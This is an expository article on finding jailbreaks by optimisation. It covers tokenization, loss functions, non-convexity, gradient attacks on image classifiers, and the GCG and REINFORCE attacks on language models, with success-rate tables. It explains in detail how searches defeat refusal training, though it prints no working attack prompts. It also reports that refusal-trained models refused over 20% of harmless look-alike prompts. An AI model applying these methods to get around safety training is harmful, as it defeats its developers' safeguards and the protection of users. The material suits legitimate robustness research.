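# Jailbreak discovery as non-convex optimisation over natural-language prompts

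## Prompts, refusals and the vocabulary of optimisation

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model give a reply its developers trained it to refuse. Users of ChatGPT wrote the first well-known ones by hand and passed them around on social media. Researchers now also find them by computation. They fix a request, leave part of the prompt open, pick a number that measures how far the model is from complying, and run a procedure that rewrites the open part until the number is low. That makes jailbreak discovery an optimisation problem. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, a paper on an open-source library of such procedures, write the problem in one line:

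minimise L(M(p ⊕ t ⊕ s), y) over all t in T

M is the model, t is the open part of the prompt, and p and s are the fixed text before and after t (⊕ joins strings). The searcher wants the output y, and the loss L is a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to y. The feasible set T contains the strings that the search may return. Safety testers use the same formula as attackers, because developers have to look for prompts that break a model to find out how robust it is.

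Most of what is unusual about this problem comes from t being text, which ordinary optimisation methods are not built to handle.

### Tokens, one-hot vectors and embeddings

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the words or parts of words that make up the model's fixed vocabulary. In *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, Phuong and Hutter (2022) illustrate the ways to split text with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which is 36 characters or 7 words long. Splitting text into characters produces very long sequences, while splitting it into whole words requires a very large vocabulary and still fails on new words. Current models therefore use subwords: a common word such as "is" often gets its own token, and fragments such as "ing" and "pre", together with single characters, cover everything else.

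Vocabularies have grown since Meta's Llama 2, which had 32,000 tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) lists 128,256 for Llama 3 and 200,019 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tokenizers compared in *The African Language Tax* (2026) and *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) have vocabularies of about 100,000 to 250,000 tokens. With a larger vocabulary, each token covers more text on average. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a token covers an average of 3.94 characters of English in Llama 3, compared with 3.17 in Llama 2, so twenty tokens of ordinary prose are about 79 characters long in Llama 3 and 63 in Llama 2.

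The model converts each token into a vector. A token's one-hot vector has a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, so in a toy vocabulary of cat, dog, tea and rain, the vector for "dog" is (0, 1, 0, 0). The model stores an embedding matrix E with one column per token. Multiplying E by a one-hot vector picks out that token's column, which is its embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. In the largest Llama 3 model, each embedding has 16,384 entries. The model also adds information about each token's position, since otherwise it would ignore word order.

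After this first step, the model only does arithmetic on vectors, which also works for vectors that belong to no token. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) therefore define the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in two ways. One version takes "hard" prompts, which are sequences of tokens, and the other takes "soft" prompts, which are sequences of arbitrary vectors, each of the right length. For example, a model can process the vector halfway between those for "cat" and "dog", although a user could not type it.

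### The probability of a reply

Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one. To produce a reply, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

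The probability of a whole reply y = (y₁, …, yₙ) to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the reply has probability 0.36. These products shrink quickly with length. A reply of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion. People therefore usually work with the negative logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum (here 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02) and gets smaller as the reply becomes more likely. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can compute this quantity for any prompt and any reply, including replies the model would almost never produce by itself.

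### What refusal training does, and what counts as a jailbreak

Refusal training changes these same probabilities. In a simple form described in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), developers mix ordinary training examples with harmful requests paired with polite refusals, then adjust the weights to minimise the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the desired replies. After training on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusal pairs, two mid-sized models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also more than 20% of harmless prompts that merely look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Touvron and colleagues print a mild refusal pair from the training data for the chat version of Llama 2, in which an annotator declines a request for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast and suggests constructive feedback.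 Many developers also use reinforcement learning, rewarding the replies that human raters prefer.

This kind of training makes refusals likely but does not rule out other replies. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) used 22 stock phrases to estimate the probability that a reply opens with a refusal, and found values between 0.52 and 0.92 for five models. Further training on harmful data lowered the probability to between 0.03 and 0.07. A jailbreak search looks for a prompt that produces a similar drop without changing the weights.

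Refusal is no longer the only safe behaviour that developers train for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. With GPT-5, it changed the reward for a reply to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both between 0 and 1, so a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail can score well. A reply without a refusal may therefore be what the developer intended rather than a successful jailbreak.

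The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as an attack through the prompt "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it by outcome. An attacker takes a request P that the model was trained to refuse, submits a modified prompt P′, and succeeds if the reply is on topic for P. Refusals count as failures, and replies that are off topic or misunderstand the request count as unclear. The outcome definition is more useful for optimisation because it keeps the original request fixed, so a search cannot succeed by replacing a forbidden question with an innocent one. Wei and colleagues did not grade replies for accuracy or quality, so an on-topic reply full of errors still counts as a success.

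### White-box and black-box access

Ben-Tov and Sharif note that the searcher's level of access to the model limits which search methods apply. A searcher with white-box access has the model's weights, and can compute exact probabilities and derivatives or feed in soft prompts. A searcher with black-box access can only submit prompts and look at outputs. Some black-box interfaces return token probabilities along with the text, while others return only the text.

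NIST defines "white-box" more strictly. Its white-box attacker also knows the training data, and an attacker who has the weights but not the data is "gray-box". By that standard, most published work on openly released models would be gray-box, but the jailbreak literature generally calls it white-box because calculating gradients requires the weights rather than the training data.

### Loss, gradient and convexity

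Suppose the thing to be chosen is an ordinary number or vector x, with loss f(x). The gradient of f at x is the vector of its partial derivatives. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The gradient also predicts the effect of a move Δ, because f(x + Δ) is approximately f(x) plus the product of Δ and the gradient. *Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2024) points out that this prediction is exact if f is linear and otherwise gets better as Δ gets smaller. For example, if f(x) = x² and x = 3, the gradient is 6. The prediction for a step of 0.1 is 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but for a step of −6 it is −27, when the true value is 9.

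A global minimum has the lowest loss of all feasible points, and a local minimum has the lowest loss among nearby feasible points. Descent only examines nearby points, so in general it is guaranteed to find no more than a local minimum. For f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + x/2, descent with small steps from x = 2 settles near x = 0.93, where the loss is about −0.52. The global minimum lies near x = −1.06, with a loss of about −1.51, but the search would have to pass through points with higher loss to reach it.

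Convexity rules this out. A function f is convex if, for any two points a and b and any λ between 0 and 1,

f(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b)

The left side of the inequality is the loss at a point on the straight segment from a to b. The right side is the height, above that point, of the straight line joining the two ends of the graph. A convex function never rises above this line. Suppose that x is a local minimum of a convex function and that a point y anywhere else has a lower loss. At a small fraction λ of the way from x to y, the loss is at most (1 − λ)f(x) + λf(y), which is less than f(x). There are therefore better points arbitrarily close to x, which contradicts the assumption that x is a local minimum. Every local minimum of a convex function is therefore global. Descent with suitably small steps does not get trapped, the search is finished when the gradient is zero, and the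 starting point affects only how long the search takes.

### What "local" means for token sequences

The convexity inequality assumes that every point on the segment between a and b is available. Token sequences have no such points between them. In one-hot form, the midpoint between "cat" and "dog" is (½, ½, 0, 0), which is not a token. The set of prompts is therefore not convex, and the argument that justified descent no longer applies, because a tiny step from x towards y leaves the feasible set.

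The ordinary notion of "nearby" also fails. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so no prompt has another within a radius of 1. Every prompt would then count as a local minimum, and the term would be useless. A useful definition has to specify which prompts are neighbours. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between prompts by the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. The natural neighbourhood of a prompt is then the set of all prompts at distance one, which are those a single-token substitution can reach. A local minimum is a prompt that no such substitution improves.

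Defining a prompt's neighbours as those that differ by one token substitution is a convention with some odd effects. Replacing "cat" with "cats" counts as the same distance as replacing it with "rain". Swapping two adjacent words takes two substitutions, so the result is not a neighbour. A prompt that is a local minimum under single substitutions may not be one if the search can change two tokens at once, but the choice of neighbourhood does not affect whether a prompt is a global minimum.

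Small neighbourhoods are attractive because the full space is so large. If a suffix, a run of tokens added after the request, has 20 free positions and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds. Including shorter suffixes would increase the total by only about one part in 32,000.

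| Model | Vocabulary | Suffixes of 20 tokens | Single-substitution neighbours of one suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 1.3 × 10⁹⁰ | 639,980 |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰² | 2,565,100 |
| GPT-4o | 200,019 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰⁶ | 4,000,360 |

A single position in a prompt has only 32,000 possible tokens in Llama 2, so trying them all is practical. Wang and colleagues did this at four positions in each of 20 prompts, which would take about 2.6 million loss evaluations for a model with a vocabulary of that size.

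Even a search space this large may not contain a prompt that produces the reply the searcher wants. Under greedy decoding each prompt yields one reply, so 10⁹⁰ suffixes attached to one request yield at most 10⁹⁰ different replies, a tiny fraction of all possible texts a hundred tokens long. Soft prompts, which can consist of arbitrary vectors, are also limited. Meyer and colleagues proved that, because computers store numbers with finite precision, soft prompts of a given length can produce only finitely many replies, and that some replies longer than a fixed multiple of the prompt's length cannot be produced. This limit matters most when the searcher wants a particular long text word for word, and less for a jailbreak, which needs only one of the very many replies that would count as on topic.

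The search is hard because, in a language model, a token's effect on the loss depends on the tokens around it. The best choice at one position can change when another position does, and a suffix that no single substitution improves may still be far worse than the best one. If each position contributed separately to the loss, the size of the search space alone would not make the search hard. One could try every token at each position in turn, keep the best, and reach the global minimum after 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 evaluations.

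## Gradient attacks on image classifiers, and what changes when the input is text

Attacks on image classifiers come close to the easy case in which each part of the input contributes separately to the loss. An image classifier is a neural network that maps a picture's pixel values to a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". More than a decade ago, researchers found that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give the wrong label. They call the altered images adversarial examples. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers who turned to language models began by treating jailbreaks as if they were the same problem.

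### Maximising the loss near a clean image

Let x be a clean image, written as a vector of pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attack as

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S

L is typically minus the log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so a high loss means the correct label is unlikely. Putting a minus sign in front of L turns this into a minimisation, like the problem for prompts. The feasible set S usually allows each pixel to change by at most ε, which makes it an ℓ∞ ball around x. A common limit, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give as an example in *Position*, is 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. The limit is a proxy for the requirement that the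 picture still looks the same to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that no such measure of distance matches human perception perfectly.

For a small δ, the loss is approximately L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the n pixels. The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. Each pixel appears in one term of the sum, and the limit on one pixel does not depend on the others, so the terms can be maximised one by one. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The exact solution of the linearised problem is therefore

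δ = ε sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient. For logistic regression, in which the probability depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels, the method finds the worst change in the ball exactly, not just approximately. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

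Small pixel changes can flip a classifier's label because their effects on the score add up across many pixels. Suppose a toy classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and it labels an image "cat" when the score is positive. If an attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers each of the others by 0.02, the score rises by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2.0. In a logistic regression, a rise from −1 to +1 takes the probability of "cat" from 27% to 73%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.06. With only ten pixels, even the best attack of this size would move it by 0.02.

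Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at the clean image becomes less reliable further out in the ball. Projected gradient descent, the main tool of Mądry and colleagues, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α sign(gₖ))

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, gₖ is the gradient at that image and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any point outside the feasible set to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel separately. For example, if ε is 0.02, a pixel that was 0.50 in the clean image can be at most 0.52. If it is now 0.515, a step of 0.01 takes it to 0.525 and the projection brings it back to 0.52.

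### The Carlini-Wagner loss

Carlini and Wagner studied a variant in which the attacker picks a target label t and looks for the smallest change that produces it. They minimise the size of the change plus c × f(x + δ), where f measures how far the classifier is from answering t and the constant c sets the balance between the two. They compared seven choices of f and built their attack on the most effective one. It uses the logits Z, which are the raw scores that the network computes for the labels before it converts them into probabilities:

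f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The loss f is the lead of the best competing label over the target, but it can't fall below −κ. Suppose an image scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, and the target is dog. Cat leads dog by 2, so f = 2. If a changed image scores 3.5 for cat and 4 for dog, the lead is −0.5, and with κ = 0 the loss is 0. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target leads by that amount. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, calls this a margin loss. It is useful because it stops falling once the target leads by κ, so further search can go towards making the change smaller.

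The choice of loss greatly affected the search. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen target labels, Carlini and Wagner's attack always succeeded with the loss above. When they computed the same lead from probabilities instead of logits, the attack succeeded in only 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how they kept the pixels in range. Both versions of the loss reach zero on exactly the same images, but when a classifier is confident, its probabilities are almost flat, so the gradient gives the search little guidance. For one of the other losses they tried, the average gradient was about one millionth at the clean image and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

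### Many maxima of similar height

The image problem is also non-convex. Mądry and colleagues call the loss "highly non-concave" (concavity is the counterpart of convexity for a maximisation). Earlier researchers had concluded that the problem was intractable and solved the linearised version instead. To see how bad the local maxima were, Mądry and colleagues took five images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image and let each run continue until the loss stopped rising.

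The runs ended at many different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the line between two of them, so they did not lie on one plateau. Yet their losses were very similar, with no outliers. This was true of both ordinary networks and networks trained on adversarial examples, although the latter had much lower losses.

Non-convexity therefore makes an attack hard only when local optima differ a lot in quality and the search seldom reaches the good ones. In these experiments, almost all local maxima were about equally good, and an attacker needs only one that produces a wrong label.

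This result has limits. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a few much higher maxima could exist in places that gradient methods rarely reach. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

### What changes with text

Digital images are discrete, as text is, since each pixel value has only 256 levels. Discreteness alone therefore doesn't explain why text is harder to attack. Carlini and Wagner ignored the discreteness of images during the search and rounded the result at the end, which made their adversarial examples slightly worse. Where that mattered, they adjusted one pixel at a time to restore the attack, and this never failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/510. In the toy classifier, that could undo at most 0.2 of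 the 2.0 gained.

Pixel levels are ordered and closely spaced, so level 131 has nearly the same effect as 130 or 132. Tokens have no such order, and there is nothing between two of them. Wang and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method and gradient-based token substitution use the same linear estimate. That estimate is accurate for small changes to an image but much less accurate over the distance between two tokens. An image also has far more values to adjust. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072, while a 20-token suffix has only 20, so a text attack cannot rely on thousands of tiny effects adding up. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, attribute the difficulty of earlier text attacks to both the smaller number of dimensions and the harder search.

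Text attacks also have no clean input to stay near. Rando and colleagues explain that image attacks need a limit on how far the image can change because the correct label depends on the picture. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the classifier's answer, but it isn't an attack. A harmful reply is a failure whatever prompt led to it, so researchers almost always leave the set of prompts unbounded. In principle this helps the attacker, since enlarging a feasible set can't make its best point worse, but the small ball helped the search by keeping the linear estimate accurate. It also held every attack to the same limit, which made results easy to compare.

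The output also differs. An image attack can be checked by comparing two labels, and the classifier's loss measures how close the attack is to succeeding. A language model returns a sequence of tokens, and there is no formula for determining whether that sequence is harmful. Attackers therefore minimise a substitute loss, typically one that falls as a chosen opening for the reply becomes more likely. A prompt can achieve a very low substitute loss and still fail as a jailbreak.

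### Attacking language models through images and through text

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared image and text inputs on closely related models. In the language models they studied that also accept pictures, an image encoder converts the picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text embeddings. An attacker can therefore use a picture as a soft prompt and, with white-box access, follow the gradient from the reply back to the pixels.

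For text, two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA, were tested on three models. Both searched for tokens, placed before or after the user's question, that would make the model produce particular toxic words in otherwise harmless conversations.

| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no chat or safety training | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
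| LLaMA, chat training only | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna, trained to avoid harmful replies | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The image attacks used projected gradient descent, starting from random noise. They succeeded every time against LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The image attack could change many thousands of numbers by almost any amount, while the text attack had a limited number of tokens. Adding vision can also change the language model, as in LLaVA, whose developers retrained the language part. Mini GPT-4 is more informative because its developers left the weights of its language model, a Vicuna, unchanged. Safety training that had withstood nearly all the text attacks did not protect such a model against vectors that came from an image.

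That result could mean that no ordinary text has the same effect as those vectors, or that the text searches were too weak to find it. Carlini and colleagues favoured the second explanation, partly because the same methods missed prompts that brute force had shown to exist. They conjectured that a better search over text would succeed.

Zou and colleagues published an attack that uses gradients to shortlist token substitutions and then computes the true loss of a sample from the shortlist. On Vicuna, it produced the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for the best earlier method they tested and none for GBDA. On the chat version of Llama 2, it succeeded in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for the best earlier method.

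These results confirmed the conjecture that a better text search could make such models misbehave, but they did not make text as easy to attack as images. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues still described gradient attacks on text as unreliable and generally recommended methods that work on the text directly. They adapted several kinds of search to each target and defeated 12 published defences, most in more than 90% of attempts, so the models were clearly vulnerable. But skilled people routinely outperformed the existing automated attacks on language models, whereas simple gradient methods had been far more effective than any person against image classifiers.

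### Why classifiers have adversarial examples

Researchers still disagree about why a small change to an image is enough to fool a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks behave almost linearly, so that many small effects add up as they do in the toy classifier. Carlini and Wagner found some support for this, since the target label's score rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against a strict version of this idea. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and an image and its adversarial example lay on different pieces, with more joins along the attack direction than along a random one. The two findings are compatible because a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall.

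Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all possible images to which it gives that label with a probability above a high threshold, usually 0.9. To sample from the set for "cat", they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network is that confident that the noise is a cat. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

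(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal directions and D is the number of pixel values. Samples that vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2.

For an ordinary network on photographs with 3,072 pixel values, the ratio was about 3,060. For real photographs of a single class, it was about 10, or about 20 by a second measure. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that there are exponentially many images that the network confidently classifies as cats but a person would not, which they call "exponential misalignment". They found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, even when the caption was a string of random letters.

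They explain adversarial examples by arguing that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every image. In a toy model where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional image space, the expected squared distance from a random image includes a term (D − d)/6. With D = 3,072, this term is about 510 when d = 10 and only 2 when d = 3,060. If they are right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and across 18 networks they did. Even the most robust networks had sets with a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250, far above that of real photographs.

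The correlation does not show what causes what. Nobody had trained these networks specifically to reduce the dimension, so robustness training may have lowered it as a side effect. The measurements of dimension and distance also overlap. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, and a fragile network classifies a noise sample with high confidence after only a small change. The changed samples are still mostly noise, so their high dimension partly reflects how little they had to change. The authors write that the field has reached no consensus on the cause.

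Salvatore and colleagues leave language to future work, but think it likely that, for any given next token, exponentially many nonsense sequences make that token highly probable. If they are right, a very large number of prompts produce a chosen opening. Those prompts could still be a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, and a search that changes one token at a time could miss them.

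## What is minimised: from a harmful reply to a computable loss

Making a chosen opening likely is only part of what an attacker wants, because the harm lies in the text that follows. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, therefore define the problem in terms of whole replies. They use a judge, which is a model or rule that decides whether a reply counts as harmful, and look for the feasible prompt with the highest average judge score:

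maximise E[R(y)] over all feasible prompts x, with y drawn from P(y | x)

R(y) is the judge's score for the reply y, between 0 and 1. The average score, E[R(y)], is each possible reply's probability times its score, summed over all replies. For example, if a toy model trained never to mention tea replies "tea" with probability 0.2 and "no" with probability 0.8, and the judge scores "tea" 1 and "no" 0, the average score is 0.2. If the judge is well calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the replies it scores 0.7 are harmful, the average score equals the probability that the prompt produces a harmful reply.

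The scores can also be summarised in other ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) calls the mean score over several sampled replies a jailbreak's strength and the maximum its success. A prompt whose four replies score 0.9, 0, 0 and 0 has a strength of 0.225 and a success of 0.9. The maximum describes the worst case, but it can rise and never fall as the tester samples more replies, so two maxima are comparable only if they come from the same number of replies.

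### Why the average score is hard to optimise

Nobody can add up every possible reply, so a searcher has to estimate the average from a sample. Suppose one prompt succeeds 3% of the time and another 9%. With 100 sampled replies for each, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the true gap of 6 points is less than two standard errors. A search that compares hundreds of prompts at every step would have to generate and judge tens of thousands of full replies each time. The problem is worse early on, because if a prompt succeeds once in 10,000 tries, 100 replies will contain no success 99% of the time, and almost all candidates will look equally bad.

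Sampling also prevents the searcher from backpropagating from the judge to the prompt. Because a reply is made of discrete tokens, a small change to the prompt's embeddings usually leaves the sampled reply the same and occasionally switches it to a different one. The reply's score therefore has a derivative of zero with respect to the embeddings almost everywhere.

### The token-forcing loss

The usual way round both problems is to replace the judge with a much simpler rule. The searcher picks a target string z = (z₁, …, zₘ), typically the first few words of a compliant answer, and gives a score of 1 to any reply that begins with it and 0 to all others. The average score is then just the probability that the reply begins with z, which is a product of token probabilities. Taking minus the logarithm gives the token-forcing loss:

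L(x) = −log P(z₁ | x) − log P(z₂ | x, z₁) − … − log P(zₘ | x, z₁, …, zₘ₋₁)

A target whose three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, like the short reply in the first section, has a loss of 1.02. The least likely token contributes the most. Raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut the loss to 0.55, while making the first token certain would cut it only to 0.92.

The searcher already knows the target, so this loss needs no sampling. A single run of the model on the prompt followed by the target gives all m probabilities exactly. These probabilities change smoothly with the embeddings, so a white-box searcher can compute the gradient. Some searches add a penalty for prompts that do not read like normal text, which in effect restricts the feasible set.

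The opening matters because each token depends on the earlier ones, so a reply that starts by agreeing is more likely to go on to comply. But the target opening is neither sufficient nor necessary for a harmful reply. Geisler and colleagues show a search on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, that gave the target opening a probability above 60%, yet the model finished the reply harmlessly. In other runs, models refused in their first sentences and answered the request later. A fixed target may also differ from how a model usually opens its replies. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack* that Llama 3 usually starts with a different word than the most common target does, so the search has to overcome a tendency unrelated to safety.

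### When a lower loss means a worse prompt

Consider two prompts, A and B, and ignore replies that do not begin with the target.

| Prompt | Probability of the target opening | Probability of a harmful continuation after it | Token-forcing loss | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.09 |

A search that minimises the token-forcing loss will choose A, although B produces harmful replies three times as often. The loss leaves out a term:

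−log P(opening and harm) = L(x) − log P(harm | opening)

The missing term is 3.00 for A and 0.11 for B, which brings their totals to 3.51 and 2.41. The token-forcing loss would rank prompts correctly if the missing term were the same for all of them, but a search can easily find prompts that lower the first term and raise the missing one.

An objective is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. For a loss, whenever L(a) < L(b), prompt a must be more likely to succeed than prompt b. Geisler and colleagues take this requirement from work by Tramèr and colleagues on attacks against image classifiers. They point out that with an inconsistent objective, even an all-powerful optimiser may produce a failed attack. Most work on better search methods cannot fix this, because a better optimiser would only be faster at finding a prompt that has a low loss but fails.

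A consistent loss can still be hard to minimise. The judge's score is often nearly flat, like the probabilities in Carlini and Wagner's image attacks. Geisler and colleagues found that their judge nearly always gave scores close to 0 or 1, so a search has little to guide it from one to the other.

Xiao (2026), in *TACS*, tracked the token-forcing loss and the attack success rate during a search on Llama 3 8B. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the search finds a prompt whose reply the judge counts as harmful. The loss fell steadily, while the success rate stayed low for a long time and then rose in irregular bursts. After about step 350, the loss kept falling with little or no further gain in the success rate.

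Under greedy decoding, a reply changes only when a different token becomes the most probable, so a smooth fall in the loss can produce a sudden jump in success. The bursts alone therefore do not show that the loss is inconsistent. The late plateau is better evidence, although overfitting may also contribute to it, because Xiao optimised a single suffix on 20 requests and evaluated it on a benchmark of 200.

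Xiao's remedy keeps a token-level loss but changes how the search picks among candidate prompts. It gives extra weight to the first tokens of the target and favours candidates whose gradients suggest further progress, whereas the standard rule keeps the candidate with the lowest current loss. With the same number of steps, this raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B to 96%, compared with 20.5% for the standard rule and 61.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Without the look-ahead term, it reached 80.5%. The standard rule had evidently been discarding good candidates because their current loss was slightly higher.

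### The REINFORCE estimator

Geisler and colleagues go back to the average judge score and estimate its gradient with REINFORCE, a method that Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that although a sampled reply jumps when the prompt changes, the probability of any given reply changes smoothly. The first step is to differentiate the average:

∇E[R(y)] = Σ R(y) ∇P(y | x)

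The sum runs over all replies. Only the probabilities change with x, because the judge compares each reply with the original request and not with the modified prompt. The second step uses the identity ∇P = P ∇log P, which follows from the derivative of the logarithm:

∇E[R(y)] = Σ P(y | x) R(y) ∇log P(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇log P(y | x)]

The right-hand side is again an average over replies, so a searcher can estimate it from a sample. The searcher draws some replies, has the judge score them, computes the gradient of each reply's log-probability, and averages these gradients, weighted by the scores. Each gradient is the one token forcing would use if that reply were the target, with the sign reversed. The method needs only the judge's scores, so the judge doesn't have to be differentiated.

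We can check the formula on the toy model that avoids tea. Suppose its prompt has one adjustable number θ, and the probability of "tea" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) = 0.2. The derivative of log P with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.8 for "tea" and −p = −0.2 for "no". "Tea" scores 1 and "no" scores 0, so the average weighted by probability and score is 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 × (−0.2) = 0.16. Differentiating the average score directly gives p(1 − p), which is also 0.16.

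Estimates from a few replies are noisy, so Geisler and colleagues subtract from each reply's score the average score of the other replies in the sample. If the sample contains one "tea" and three "no"s, the weights become 1 for "tea" and −⅓ for each "no". The update then raises the probability of "tea" and lowers the probability of "no". If every reply is a refusal, all the weights are zero and the search has no direction, so they also subtract a small constant, which at least moves the search away from those refusals.

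At the start of a search, a model with refusal training almost never produces a harmful reply by chance. Geisler and colleagues therefore add other replies to the random samples. They add the model's greedy reply, a reply chosen in advance (usually the target string that token forcing would use) and, once the search has found a harmful reply, that reply too. Token forcing is a biased special case of this method, in which the sample contains only the target string, with a score of 1, and never changes with the model or the prompt.

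The supplied replies make the search practical but weaken the claim to consistency. The estimated objective would converge to the average judge score with unlimited random samples. Geisler and colleagues use at most four replies, some of them hand-picked, with weights that change from step to step, so they acknowledge that their loss is "not strictly consistent". Unlike a fixed target, the loss can still adapt as the model's replies change. In one search on Llama 3 8B, the token-forcing loss of the original target fell for a while, then rose again once the greedy reply had become harmful, by which point the search was optimising for a different reply.

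### Results of the REINFORCE attacks

Geisler and colleagues added the new objective to two existing attacks. GCG, developed by Zou and colleagues, substitutes one token at a time, while the other attack applies projected gradient descent to weighted mixtures of tokens. They tested the attacks on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and judged only the greedy reply to each prompt. All the models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

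| Model | Substitution, fixed target | Substitution, REINFORCE | Projected gradient, fixed target | Projected gradient, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
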